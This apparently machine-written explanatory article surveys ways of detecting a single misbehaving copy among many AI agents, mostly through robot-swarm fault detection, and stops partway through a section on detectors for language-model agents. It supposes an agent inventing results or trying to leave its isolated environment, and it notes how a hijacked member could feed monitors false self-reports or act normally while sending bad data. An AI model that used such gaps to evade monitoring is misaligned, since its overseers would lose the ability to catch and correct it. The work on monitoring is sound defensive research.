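# Detecting a single misbehaving agent among many copies of an AI system

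## How one copy can go wrong while the rest do not

Detecting a misbehaving agent among many copies of an AI system means finding the few copies that have stopped following their instructions while the rest carry on as normal. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and calls tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Each running session of the model is an instance, or copy. All instances share the same weights, the numbers set during training, but each has its own task, context (the text it is working from), memory and tools. A fleet is all the instances of one system that an operator runs over the same period. An instance is off-protocol when it acts outside the instructions, permissions or procedure that the operator gave it, whatever the cause.

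Fleets of agents have become very large. In September 2026 OpenAI set its agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down and predict infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, running at once, solved it. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. In 88 hours they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 13 million per agent, which is far more than any staff could read. Running everything twice to compare the results would also be expensive, since the company put the price of a similar effort for a customer at $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*

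OpenAI kept monitoring and isolation in place throughout and mentioned no misbehaviour. But suppose one agent had started to invent results, or to look for a way out of its isolated environment, while the other 9,999 did mathematics. The detection problem is to find that agent in the records of all 10,000, in time to act, without flagging so many well-behaved agents that people stop checking the flags.

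### Why identical copies behave differently

Copies of a model often behave differently because the operator asked them to. OpenAI told some groups of agents to try to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to try to disprove it. It also moved agents over from other problems partway through, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. An agent that behaved very differently from the others might therefore just have been given different instructions.

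One copy can also go wrong by chance. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services can return different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. These differences compound in an agent, because a slightly different search returns a different page, which leads to a different next step.

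Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured the effect by asking agents built on four models 200 questions, ten times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different action sequences per ten runs, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, examined which parts of the behaviour vary. Six models did 19 office-style tasks ten times each, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools (a search query, a date, an address) scored 0.69, and only 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks. Fewer than 5% of the final answers matched word for word.

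So a detector has to allow for a lot of innocent variation. The order of tool calls looks like the best thing to compare for catching honest mistakes, but some misbehavior shows only in the arguments. In Yagubyan's data, a model got 90% of its runs right where it largely kept to one order and 61% elsewhere, while variation in the arguments had no measurable relationship with success. But an agent that emails a customer list to a stranger calls the same tool as one that emails it to the sales team. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

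Other differences come from outside the model. An instance that reads web pages or emails can encounter text that someone planted to redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. An instance that keeps notes between sessions can store a false one and act on it weeks later. Someone may alter a tool so that it returns false results or has a misleading description. Each of these problems affects only the instances that read that page or email, hold that note or call that tool.

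Copies can also differ in the infrastructure that runs them. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three overlapping bugs in the late summer of 2025, which were in its infrastructure rather than in the models themselves. In its worst hour, a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of three models for several days, and a compiler bug affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and users' reports were confusing and did not point to a single cause.

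### A broken robot and a misled instance

Researchers in swarm robotics have worked on a similar detection problem for about two decades. A robot swarm consists of many robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages, without a central controller. Like the agents in an AI fleet, the robots usually share one design, but robots and AI agents go wrong for different reasons.

A robot's fault, such as a burnt-out motor or a dust-covered sensor, is usually in that robot alone. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, notes that earlier researchers mostly injected sudden electrical or mechanical failures into a minority of the robots and left the rest healthy.

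If one instance of an AI agent misbehaves after reading a planted instruction, any other copy would probably do the same after reading the same text. All the copies may share the tendency to misbehave, even if only one has met the context that triggers it. Shutting down that instance therefore does little to fix the problem, because a fresh copy given the same context may misbehave too. But the operator can replay the context on other copies and study what happens.

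*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005), an analysis of failures in robot swarms, separates random errors, caused by failing components, from systematic errors, caused by the design. A misconfigured server is close to a random error. An instance that obeys a planted instruction shows a systematic error, even if no other instance in the fleet does so that day. If every instance encounters the same trigger, they all go wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

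### Faults, malicious members and Byzantine members

A fault is an unintended defect, in a member or in the systems around it, that makes the member behave in ways its designers did not intend. A malicious member works against the operator's purpose, because an attacker has taken control of it or because training has left it with aims of its own, and it may change its behaviour to avoid detection. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing and describes a member that may behave in any way, including sending false messages or sending conflicting messages to different neighbours.

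The word Byzantine applies regardless of motive, both to a robot whose damaged radio sends out garbage and to a hijacked instance that lies. A method that withstands Byzantine members therefore handles both faults and malice. A method tested only on faults may not handle malice, because a malicious member, unlike a broken motor, can change its behaviour in response to the detector.

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) distinguishes endogenous detection, in which a robot finds a fault in itself, from exogenous detection, in which robots find faults in one another. A robot can detect its own broken sensor or wheel, but usually not the failure of its power supply or onboard computer, because it can no longer run the check. O'Keeffe adds that a faulty robot may be "unable or unwilling" to identify itself as faulty.

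Language models have a poor record of detecting their own errors, even innocent ones. Mehta asked three models to rate their confidence after each run and compared those ratings with a simple count of how far repeated runs agreed. The score is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspect than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. Agreement between runs scored 0.65 to 0.74, while the models' own ratings scored 0.48 to 0.55, even though nothing in the experiment gave the models a reason to mislead.

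### Counting a detector's mistakes

A false positive is a well-behaved member that the detector flags, and a false negative is a misbehaving member that it misses. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 instances, 50 of them off-protocol:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 40 | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Well-behaved | 19 (false positives) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

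The false positive rate is the share of well-behaved instances that the detector wrongly flags in a given period, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged instances that are misbehaving, here 40 out of 59, or 68%. Recall is the share of misbehaving instances that the detector flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.68 × 0.80 / (0.68 + 0.80), or about 0.73. It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. Accuracy is a bad guide here because a detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate on this fleet.

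### How swarm robotics came to need detection

Early swarm robotics researchers did not expect to need detectors. Şahin (2005), in *Swarm Robotics*, gave robustness as one of the main motivations for the field and took social insects as the model. If one robot fails, another makes up for the loss. The swarm has no central part to destroy, simple robots have less that can break, and many sensors average out the noise. Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, wrote that fault tolerance in a sense "comes for free" in swarms.

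Winfield and Nembrini examined that claim on a swarm that moves to a beacon and surrounds it. Each robot regularly broadcasts an "I am here" message that lists its neighbours. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with the lost one. If too few are, it turns round, on the assumption that it is drifting out of the group. Robots that can sense the beacon turn round whenever they lose a connection. This difference in movement carries the whole swarm towards the beacon.

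A study of robot swarms examined how six kinds of failure affected five swarm behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor one and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot stops moving while its radio keeps working. Its neighbours still try to stay close to it, so it anchors the swarm. By contrast, a robot that loses all power drops out of the radio network, and the others steer round it as an obstacle.

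A rough formula in the same paper shows why numbers alone do not help. Let *a* be the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and *d* the probability that it dies completely. The reliability of a swarm of *N* robots is then

R = (1 − a)^N − d^N

The first term is the chance that no robot is an anchor, and the second is the chance that every robot is dead. Adding robots soon makes the second term negligible, but each added robot could be an anchor. With *a* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.1, the best swarm size is between three and four robots. Winfield and Nembrini urged caution about that result, and the formula does assume that a single anchor can stop the whole swarm. They still judged their swarm robust overall.

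*On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Bjerknes and Winfield, 2013) reported measurements from ten e-pucks, small wheeled laboratory robots that again had to travel to a beacon as a group. No robot could sense the beacon's direction. Each robot avoided close neighbours and turned back towards the group if it had gone 2.5 seconds without an avoidance manoeuvre. Robots in direct view of the beacon kept slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked by others, and this small difference moved the group towards the beacon as long as at least five robots were working.

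The experimenters disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear, over ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to pass a robot that causes no delay) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, in the six runs that reached the beacon |

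With two anchors, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what would happen to larger swarms. They used a standard model in which a system of *N* parts works as long as at least *k* of them do:

P = Σ (from i = k to N) C(N, i) · r^i · (1 − r)^(N−i), with r = e^(−t/M)

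Here *r* is the chance that one robot still works after time *t*, *M* is the mean time before a robot fails, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*. Larger swarms of this kind are wider and slower, so the time they need to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to their size, at about 88 seconds per robot, or 59 minutes for 40 robots. With *M* at eight hours, a figure from an earlier study of 13 robots, each robot has about an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so the expected number of failures is 4.6. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can cope with 10% of its robots failing, which is four in this case, so its reliability is about 0.5. Tripling *M* to 24 hours raises the size of the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70.

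The 10% limit is an extrapolation from ten robots, and the model assumes every failure is of the worst kind, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Bjerknes and Winfield replied that one counterexample refutes a general assumption of robustness, which seems right. Later work has accepted the point. Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, writes that adding robots cannot solve the problems caused by partly failed robots, and Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, still describe most artificial swarms as brittle.

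The arithmetic of width and speed has no counterpart in software, but the anchor probably does. An operator can restart an instance that crashes and goes silent, but an instance that keeps running on a false premise goes on sending messages that others read and build on. Checking that each instance is still running does not catch this. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* describes robots that flash their lights in synchrony so that their neighbours can spot one that has stopped working. Shefi and colleagues note that, with such signals in general, a robot that is stuck but still broadcasting can go undetected.

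Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that large swarms need an "immune response", an active way of dealing with failed or rogue members. Researchers have since developed three families of methods that could form part of such a response. Outlier detection flags members whose behaviour is rare or far from that of the others. In mutual checking, members test, accuse or rate one another, and the group combines their verdicts. Resilient consensus lets the honest members agree on a sound value even when some members are Byzantine, often without identifying them.

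## How robot swarms spot a member that behaves differently

Robots in a swarm can watch one another while they work, and several detectors use these observations to find a robot that behaves differently from the rest. Later researchers build on the 2017 system of Tarapore and colleagues, or compare their work with it, more often than any other. This system treats behaviour that most robots show as normal, and behaviour that only a few show as a sign of a fault.

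This means nobody has to describe normal behaviour in advance. Millard's robots, by contrast, need an accurate model of each neighbour's controller, because they simulate the neighbour and compare the prediction with what it really does. Other detectors compare the robots' scores at the task, but many tasks don't produce a score often enough. The 2017 system still needs some expert knowledge. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* that somebody has to know the robots well enough to choose which features of their behaviour to record.

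### Six yes/no questions about a neighbour

The robots are e-pucks, as in the beacon experiments of Bjerknes and Winfield, with an extra board that measures the distance and direction of other robots up to a metre away. Ten times a second, each robot updates a feature vector for every robot it can see. A feature vector is a fixed list of values that summarises a member's behaviour over a period. Here it has six entries, each 1 for yes or 0 for no:

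| Feature | Question about the observed robot |
|---|---|
| F1 | Has it had a neighbour within 15 cm for most of the last 10 seconds? |
| F2 | Has it had a neighbour between 15 and 30 cm away for most of the last 10 seconds? |
| F3 | Has it covered more than 15% of the distance it could have covered at full speed? |
| F4 | Does it change direction while moving in more than 5% of observations? |
| F5 | Does it do so with another robot within 30 cm in more than 5% of observations? |
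| F6 | Does it do so with no robot within 30 cm in more than 5% of observations? |

For F1 and F2, the observer has to work out how far apart two other robots are. It knows its own distance to each of them, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the angle *φ* between them, so it can use the law of cosines:

d = √(d₁² + d₂² − 2·d₁·d₂·cos φ)

If two robots are 40 cm and 30 cm away and 15° apart, they are about 13 cm from each other and count as close neighbours.

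Turning is harder to measure from outside, so the observed robot measures its own angular acceleration (how quickly its rate of turning changes) and broadcasts it. The observer multiplies this by the distance it has seen the robot travel in five seconds, each as a fraction of its maximum, and counts a change of direction if the product is above 0.1. A robot stuck against a wall with its wheels slipping therefore does not count as turning. But three of the six features depend on a number that the observed robot supplies. Although a broken robot would not deliberately falsify this number, a hijacked one could broadcast zero and never appear to turn.

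Robots often see one another only briefly, so the observer smooths its estimate of how often a robot turns. After *D* observations with *X* changes of direction, the estimate is (1 + X) / (2 + D). With 98 observations and three changes, the estimate is 4%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the observer decides that the robot does not turn often.

Each robot then sends its neighbours the feature vectors it has estimated. For every observed robot, it takes the majority answer to each question, counting each voter once. This reduces the errors from noisy, short-range sensors.

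### Tolerating common behaviour and attacking rare behaviour

Tarapore and colleagues used the crossregulation model from immunology to decide which feature vectors are normal. This model is a set of equations that describe how the immune system can attack germs while tolerating the body's own tissue. Antigen-presenting cells display fragments of the material they encounter. Effector T-cells can attack a fragment they recognise, and regulatory T-cells suppress the effector cells.

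Each robot runs these equations on its own computer. The fragments are feature vectors, and a vector gets as many presenting cells as there are neighbours showing it. With six yes/no features there are 2⁶ = 64 possible vectors, so there are 64 types of T-cell, each with one of those vectors as its receptor. How strongly T-cell type *i* binds to vector *j* is its affinity:

θ(i, j) = exp(−H(i, j) / c)

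*H* is the Hamming distance, the number of features in which the receptor and the vector differ. The cross-reactivity *c* sets how strongly a T-cell responds to vectors that resemble its receptor but don't match it exactly. The experiments set *c* to 0.15. At that value, a perfect match has an affinity of 1 and a vector that differs in one feature has an affinity of about 0.001, so in practice each T-cell type responds only to its own vector.

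A presenting cell has room for three T-cells. An effector cell on it multiplies if no regulatory cell is there, while a regulatory cell multiplies only if an effector cell is there. If few presenting cells carry a vector, the equations always end with only effector cells, and the vector triggers an attack. If many carry it, either kind of cell can come to dominate, but the experimenters chose starting numbers that make regulatory cells dominate, which prevents an attack.

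To reach its verdict on vector *j*, the robot adds up the effector cells *E* and the regulatory cells *R* of all 64 types, weighted by affinity:

E(j) = Σ θ(i, j) · E(i)  and  R(j) = Σ θ(i, j) · R(i)

It accepts the vector as normal if R(j) is larger than E(j), and classes it as abnormal if E(j) is larger.

Suppose that a robot in a flock can see 12 others. Eleven of them have neighbours at both distances, keep moving and turn when others are near, which gives the vector 111110. The twelfth has lost both motors. It has neighbours but neither moves nor turns, so its vector is 110000. The cell counts below are invented, but they follow the pattern that the model produces:

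| | 111110 | 110000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours showing it | 11 | 1 |
| Effector cells of the matching type | 200 | 120 |
| Regulatory cells of the matching type | 900 | 40 |
| Verdict | normal | abnormal |

The two vectors differ in three features, so with *c* = 0.15 the affinity between them is exp(−3 / 0.15), or about two in a billion. The common vector's 900 regulatory cells and 200 effector cells therefore have almost no effect on the odd vector. The odd vector's own 120 effector cells outnumber its 40 regulatory cells, so the robot flags it as abnormal. If *c* were 1.5, the affinity would be 0.135. The odd vector would then have 40 + 0.135 × 900 ≈ 162 regulatory cells against 120 + 0.135 × 200 = 147 effector cells, and the robot would accept it as normal. So *c* controls how unusual a robot's behavior has to be before the swarm flags it.

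A single verdict from one robot is unreliable, so each robot collects 90 verdicts over nine seconds and goes with the majority. In the tenth second, the robots vote by sending out their judgements of the feature vectors around them. A robot that receives more than five votes on a vector adds the result to a list, which spreads through the swarm. Every robot then clears its list and the cycle starts again, so a robot that recovers does not stay flagged.

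Tarapore and colleagues chose five by trial and error to limit false positives. Collecting verdicts for longer always reduced false positives and delayed detection. They suggest a long window where dealing with a suspect takes a lot of resources, and a short one where a faulty robot could be catastrophic. The voting depends on nearby robots keeping the same time. When the experimenters put the robots' clocks about five seconds out of step, the swarm found the faulty robot in 80% of runs instead of 90%, and the average time to find it rose from 51 to 127 seconds.

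### What the simulations found

The main experiment used 20 simulated e-pucks, one of them faulty, in an arena three metres square, with realistic noise on the sensors and wheels. In four of the five tasks, all the robots did the same thing: gather, spread out, move as a flock or home in on a beacon. In the fifth, foraging, some robots searched while others signalled that they had found something or carried it back to a nest.

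There were seven types of fault. Three made the four front proximity sensors stick at zero, stick at maximum or return random values. One added large random errors to the range-and-bearing readings. The other three stopped the left wheel, the right wheel or both. Each of the 35 combinations of task and fault had 20 ten-minute runs, and the score was the share of time in which the swarm's vote identified the faulty robot.

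| Fault | Uniform tasks | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel faults; proximity sensors stuck at maximum or random | 0.89 | 0.84 (average, including the next row) |
| Proximity sensors stuck at zero | 0.55 | included above |
| Random errors in range and bearing | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The 0.55 and 0.32 are averages of very uneven results, with standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.41. The swarm detected these faults most of the time in some runs and hardly at all in others.

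In a separate set of runs, all 20 robots were healthy. The swarm correctly accepted them 97% of the time when homing, 98% when spreading out or foraging, and 99% when gathering or flocking. So the vote wrongly flagged a healthy robot 1% to 3% of the time. On average, that is less than one robot at any given moment in a swarm of 20, but it would be dozens in a fleet of thousands.

In some of these false positives, the flagged robots really were behaving unusually. In two of the flocking runs, between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds before they met the flock, while all the others had joined within 30 seconds. The swarm flagged these robots, which were late only because of where they had started.

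### Why the swarm missed some faults

Many of the misses happened because the fault left no trace in the robot's behaviour. Robots that are spreading out don't use the range-and-bearing readings to steer, so wrong readings don't change how they move. Foraging robots spent 64% of their time searching and 28% returning to the nest, and they don't use the readings for either, which is why the score for foraging was 0.01. The fault would matter only when the robot tried to follow another robot's signal to something it had found. A detector that monitors behaviour cannot find a fault before it affects behaviour, however serious the fault may become later.

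In other cases, the neighbours compensated for the fault. A robot whose proximity sensors are stuck at zero cannot detect that it is about to hit something. The fault hardly showed in a cluster or a flock, because the healthy robots moved out of its way. The swarm detected it when the robot got stuck against a wall, away from the others. A robot with random errors in its range and bearing readings still followed a large flock, about 15 cm behind its nearest neighbour, because it only had to head in roughly the right direction. Missing these faults seems more worrying than missing one in an unused sensor, because these already affect the group. In a fleet of AI agents, a faulty instance could likewise stay hidden if other instances routinely correct its mistakes.

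Sometimes healthy robots behaved just like the faulty one. When the beacon was close to a wall, the robots could not all fit around it, and some healthy ones kept drifting in and out of range. A robot with faulty range and bearing readings did the same, so the swarm classified it as normal.

Tarapore and colleagues suggest that each robot could also compute its own feature vector and compare it with the one its neighbours report. If a robot's own vector shows it avoiding others but its neighbours' vector shows it moving straight ahead, the robot would have evidence that it is faulty. This would help with the compensated faults, provided that the robot reports truthfully and its computer still works.

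### Changing the task without raising alarms

Operators will want to give a swarm new tasks, and a detector with a fixed definition of normal behaviour would then flag every robot. The crossregulation model avoids this because each robot keeps updating its cell populations from its neighbours' current behaviour. Once most neighbours have adopted the new behaviour, the regulatory cells keep it from being flagged.

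To test this, the experimenters had 20 healthy robots do one task for 500 seconds, switch to another for the next 500, and then return to the first. The robots switched either all at once or one at a time, 12.5 or 25 seconds apart. For all three pairs of tasks, the average share of false positives was no more than 0.01, and the speed of the changeover made no significant difference.

When the robots switch one at a time, the first few are in a minority for a while, so much of the wrongly flagged time could fall on them even though the average is low. With 20 robots and runs of 1,500 seconds, an average of 0.01 allows for up to 300 seconds of wrongly flagged time per run, summed across all the robots.

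In another test, the experimenters changed the environment instead, removing the item that the foragers were collecting and later putting a source four times as large right beside the nest. After the removal, the number of searching robots rose by about 82% and the number carrying things home fell by about 89%. False positives rose to 0.03 during this shift, which took about 140 seconds, and were close to zero after the new source appeared.

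The drawback of learning normal behaviour from the group is that a fault shared by most of the robots also becomes normal.

### Real robots and trained classifiers

All of these results come from simulation, partly because e-pucks are expensive. Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, then tested the approach on seven physical robots, using three standard swarm tasks and several types of fault in sensors and actuators (the parts that move the robot). They report that the robots reliably detected one another's faults, even when the swarm changed its behaviour partway through. Most earlier studies of fault detection in swarms had used only simulation, with one type of fault or one task. Seven robots are still very few for a method that relies on comparing many neighbours, and the test does not show how well the method would work with hundreds.

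Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, kept the observing and the voting but replaced the immune model with classifiers trained on labelled examples. One was logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The other combined many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. They also replaced the yes/no answers with five numbers: the speeds of the two wheels, the distance to the nearest neighbour, the average distance to the neighbours and the distance travelled. A classifier can then learn thresholds from the examples, whereas in the 2017 system people had to choose them, such as 15 cm.

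In simulation, the trained classifiers often did better than the crossregulation model. They also kept working when a large share of the robots was faulty, because they did not define normal behavior by what the current majority was doing. However, training them requires someone to run the swarm with known faults beforehand and label the results. The robots also can no longer vote on the features, because five numbers need at least 160 bits and a message in the 2017 system holds only 32. Both classifiers still take the wheel speeds from the observed robot's own broadcasts.

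### Wear that builds up slowly

The faults described so far appear suddenly and at full strength. In the field, one of the most common causes of failure is dust and debris gradually building up on motors and sensors. This affects all the robots at once, at different speeds, so a robot doesn't go from healthy to faulty at any one moment, and most of the swarm may not be healthy.

O'Keeffe designed a detector for this case, again based on a model of the immune system. Each robot cuts its recent behaviour into snippets of five seconds. A snippet for the motors records speed, rate of turning and power use. A snippet for the range sensor records the shortest distance at which the robot can sense a neighbour that cannot sense it back, because a worn transmitter can only be noticed with another robot's help. The robot treats each distinct snippet as an antibody with a population *x*, which starts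 at zero and changes at the rate

dx/dt = m(self) · (1 + k₁ · m(known faults)) − k₂ · Σ m(neighbour) − k₃

Here m(self) measures how closely the snippet matches the robot's own last 50 seconds, m(known faults) its match with the closest entry in a library of faulty snippets, and each m(neighbour) its match with another robot's last 50 seconds. The snippet's population grows if the robot keeps behaving that way and shrinks if the other robots behave that way too. The robot deletes a snippet whose population falls below zero, and the swarm treats the robot as faulty if any population rises above one.

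For the motors, *k*₁ is 0.24, *k*₂ is 0.3 and *k*₃ is 1.2. In a swarm of ten with no known faults in the library, a snippet might match the robot's own recent behaviour with a score of 3. If each of the nine neighbours matches it with a score of 1, the rate is 3 − 0.3 × 9 − 1.2 = −0.9 and the snippet disappears. If each neighbour matches it with a score of only 0.1, the rate is 3 − 0.27 − 1.2 = 1.53 and the population soon crosses the threshold. If the snippet also matched a known fault with a score of 1, the rate would rise to 2.25.

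The library can fill itself. O'Keeffe first ran the detector with an empty library and stored the snippets that it flagged, then ran it again with those snippets, and then repeated the process. In the tests, a number between 1 (perfect) and 0 (useless) described the condition of each part. Simulated swarms collected most when robots went for repair at a condition between 0.7 and 0.8, so the goal was to flag a robot once it fell to 0.75. One robot out of ten wore out while the other nine stayed above that level, and the ranges below cover three different levels of health among those nine:

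| Library | Motors: share of faulty time flagged | Motors: condition when flagged | Range sensor: share of faulty time flagged | Range sensor: condition when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 64–78% | 0.40–0.53 | 79–85% | 0.53–0.61 |
| After one round | 79–86% | 0.54–0.60 | 84–86% | 0.55–0.63 |
| After two rounds | 82–86% | 0.57–0.60 | 93–100% | 0.64–0.74 |

The detector was usually late, especially for motors, but in most cases not too late, because robots could still get back to base until their condition fell to about 0.3. O'Keeffe could not get it to flag worn motors much earlier without many false positives, partly because a robot at 0.74 behaves almost exactly like one at 0.76.

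The median share of time with a false positive was zero in all of these tests. But in further runs that counted separate alarms, the range-sensor detector with the twice-filled library produced many false ones at every swarm size. Each round had added slightly milder examples of wear to the library, so the detector began to class behaviour closer to healthy as faulty. This can happen when a detector learns from its own unchecked alarms, and using only one measurement per snippet did little to prevent it. The motor detector, which used three measurements, was much steadier.

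The method needed at least five robots to work reliably, and adding more made little difference. In ten-robot swarms, it worked with up to five robots wearing out at once. With more than five, false positives increased because the healthy robots had become the unusual ones. In the final tests, swarms of 10 or 20 robots foraged for 15 minutes while every robot wore out at an exaggerated rate. They collected 70% to 97% as much as swarms in which each robot went for repair at the best moment.

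The library also helps with repairs. An alarm does not identify the fault, so in their 2018 work O'Keeffe and colleagues had the swarm run diagnostic tests on a faulty robot and store the result, which makes similar faults quicker to diagnose later. In the newer system, when a fault was real and had a match in the library, the closest match correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both had worn out 87% of the time.

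O'Keeffe also informally compared the method with its predecessors on complete motor failure. On a measure related to the F1 score, the method and the trained classifiers both scored a perfect 1, while the crossregulation model scored 0.80 to 0.85. The swarms differed in size and task, so the gap is only a rough guide.

### Faults that come and go

Some faults are brief and recur, for example when a robot loses its GPS signal among buildings. A system that averages behaviour over ten seconds and then takes a vote may miss them, yet each one can leave an error behind. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, found no earlier method for detecting such faults in robot swarms and proposed one that compares messages instead of behaviour.

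The robots hold a formation behind a leader. Most robots receive position data from two others, called parents, which are closer to the leader in the chain of communication. Each robot also sets up backup paths to the leader in advance, through other robots within range, preferring short paths that are not too busy. It can then compare a parent's data with the data that arrives by the backup paths.

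The comparison is a likelihood-ratio test. For each backup path, the robot calculates

log [ P(data from the parent, if there is a fault) / P(data from the parent, if it agrees with the backup) ]

A high value means a fault explains the data better than ordinary noise does. The robot sets its threshold at the median of these values plus 1.5 times their interquartile range, the spread of the middle half. If at least half of the backup paths are over the threshold, it declares a fault and takes its data from a backup path until the values settle. A timer stops it from switching back and forth too quickly.

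In simulations with 20 robots, the results depended heavily on how often faults occurred. With two faulty parents and little noise, the method detected 34% of faults when the chance of a fault was 1%, and more than 90% when it was 30% or higher. With one faulty parent, detection rose from 22% to about 90% over the range tested. False positives fell as faults became more common, but with one faulty parent they started at 33% and dropped below 10% only when the chance of a fault reached about 35%. The method therefore works worst on rare faults, the kind an otherwise healthy system would have. A central monitor with access to all the data did 10 to 30 percentage points better in those conditions.

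Oğuz and colleagues also simulated 200 robots with a 10% chance of a fault, which rose to 35% during a 20-second burst. Without protection, the formation fell apart within 25 seconds. With protection, nearly all the robots held their places until the burst, about half had dropped out by the end of it, and more than 30 were still in formation after 100 seconds. Errors accumulated, so even a small share of undetected faults eventually pushed robots out of place.

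The test checks whether two accounts of the same fact agree, not whether a robot is unusual, so in principle it could catch a parent that behaves normally but sends wrong data. But it assumes that the leader and at least one path to the leader are fault-free, and the simulations covered only one kind of error, a constant offset in the data.

### Robots that misbehave on purpose

None of the experiments above included a robot that was trying to avoid detection. Carminati and colleagues treat such robots as a separate problem, and O'Keeffe leaves distinguishing malicious robots from worn ones to future work. In the 2017 system's foraging task, a robot that finds something stops and signals to the others. A hijacked robot could stop at an empty spot and signal in the same way. All six answers could then be the same for the hijacked robot as for an honest one, in which case the swarm would not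 detect it.

A swarm is harder to deceive if it relies less on what the suspect robot sends. Shefi and colleagues have healthy robots pause from time to time, because a stationary robot can see more easily which of the others are moving. This needs only a camera, so a stuck robot cannot hide its fault through what it broadcasts. The method would not expose a robot that moves normally but sends false information about something else.

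*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) deals with deliberate misbehaviour in a swarm of robots that spread out to cover an area. A neural network learns to predict how likely a robot's movement is, given the positions of the whole swarm, and a separate rule uses the prediction to class the robot as normal or antagonistic. The method checks whether the movement makes sense for a robot in that position, which is a stricter test than whether other robots are moving in a similar way. An earlier version had trouble with more advanced antagonistic strategies, so the 2025 version changed the network, the rule and the way the swarm is described to catch them.

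## Spotting an odd one out among language-model agents

Researchers have mainly used three kinds of evidence to spot a misbehaving language-model agent: the messages that agents send, the tools that they call, and their activations, which are the numbers inside the neural network while it processes a text. Most detectors turn this evidence into a vector and measure how far the vector is from normal, much as the robots do. The robots' vectors held six yes/no answers that a person could read, but a vector for a message or an activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually none of them means anything on its own.

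| Evidence | How it becomes a vector | What counts as far from normal | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | A small language model converts the text into numbers | Little similarity to the other agents' messages | Whoever runs the group of agents |
| Tool calls | A language model summarises each call and another converts the summary into numbers; some detectors use the sequence of calls directly | Calls that are rare in other runs, or a sequence that normal runs never showed | Whoever controls the connection between the agents and their tools |
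| Activations | The detector reads them from the network | A large angle from the average of normal runs | Whoever runs the model itself |

A company that uses a model through an API can store its agents' messages and tool calls but normally cannot read the model's activations. The model's provider can read them, as can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

### Comparing what agents write

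*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for groups of agents that discuss a question and settle on an answer. In each round, every agent reads the latest answers of the agents it is connected to and writes its own. The connections form a graph, which may be a chain, a tree, a star with one agent in the middle, or a random network. An attacker who controls a few of the agents can use them to persuade the others to accept a wrong answer.

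An existing model called SentenceBERT converts each answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each agent, the detector puts together three of these: the agent's own vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average of the whole group. The group average helps when several attackers sit next to one another and agree. A small neural network then converts all this into a single vector *z* for each agent, and the anomaly score of agent *i* in a group of *N* is

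s(i) = −(1/N) · Σ sim(z(i), z(j))

Here sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sum includes agent *i* itself. Suppose four agents in a group of five have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.3 to the fifth. Each of these four agents scores −(1 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 5 = −0.8. The fifth scores −(1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5 = −0.44, which is the highest score, so it is the most suspect.

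The neural network needs examples of odd behaviour to learn from, but nobody has to supply real attacks. The training data come from normal conversations, and the software creates fake misbehaviour by adding noise to the vectors of some randomly chosen agents:

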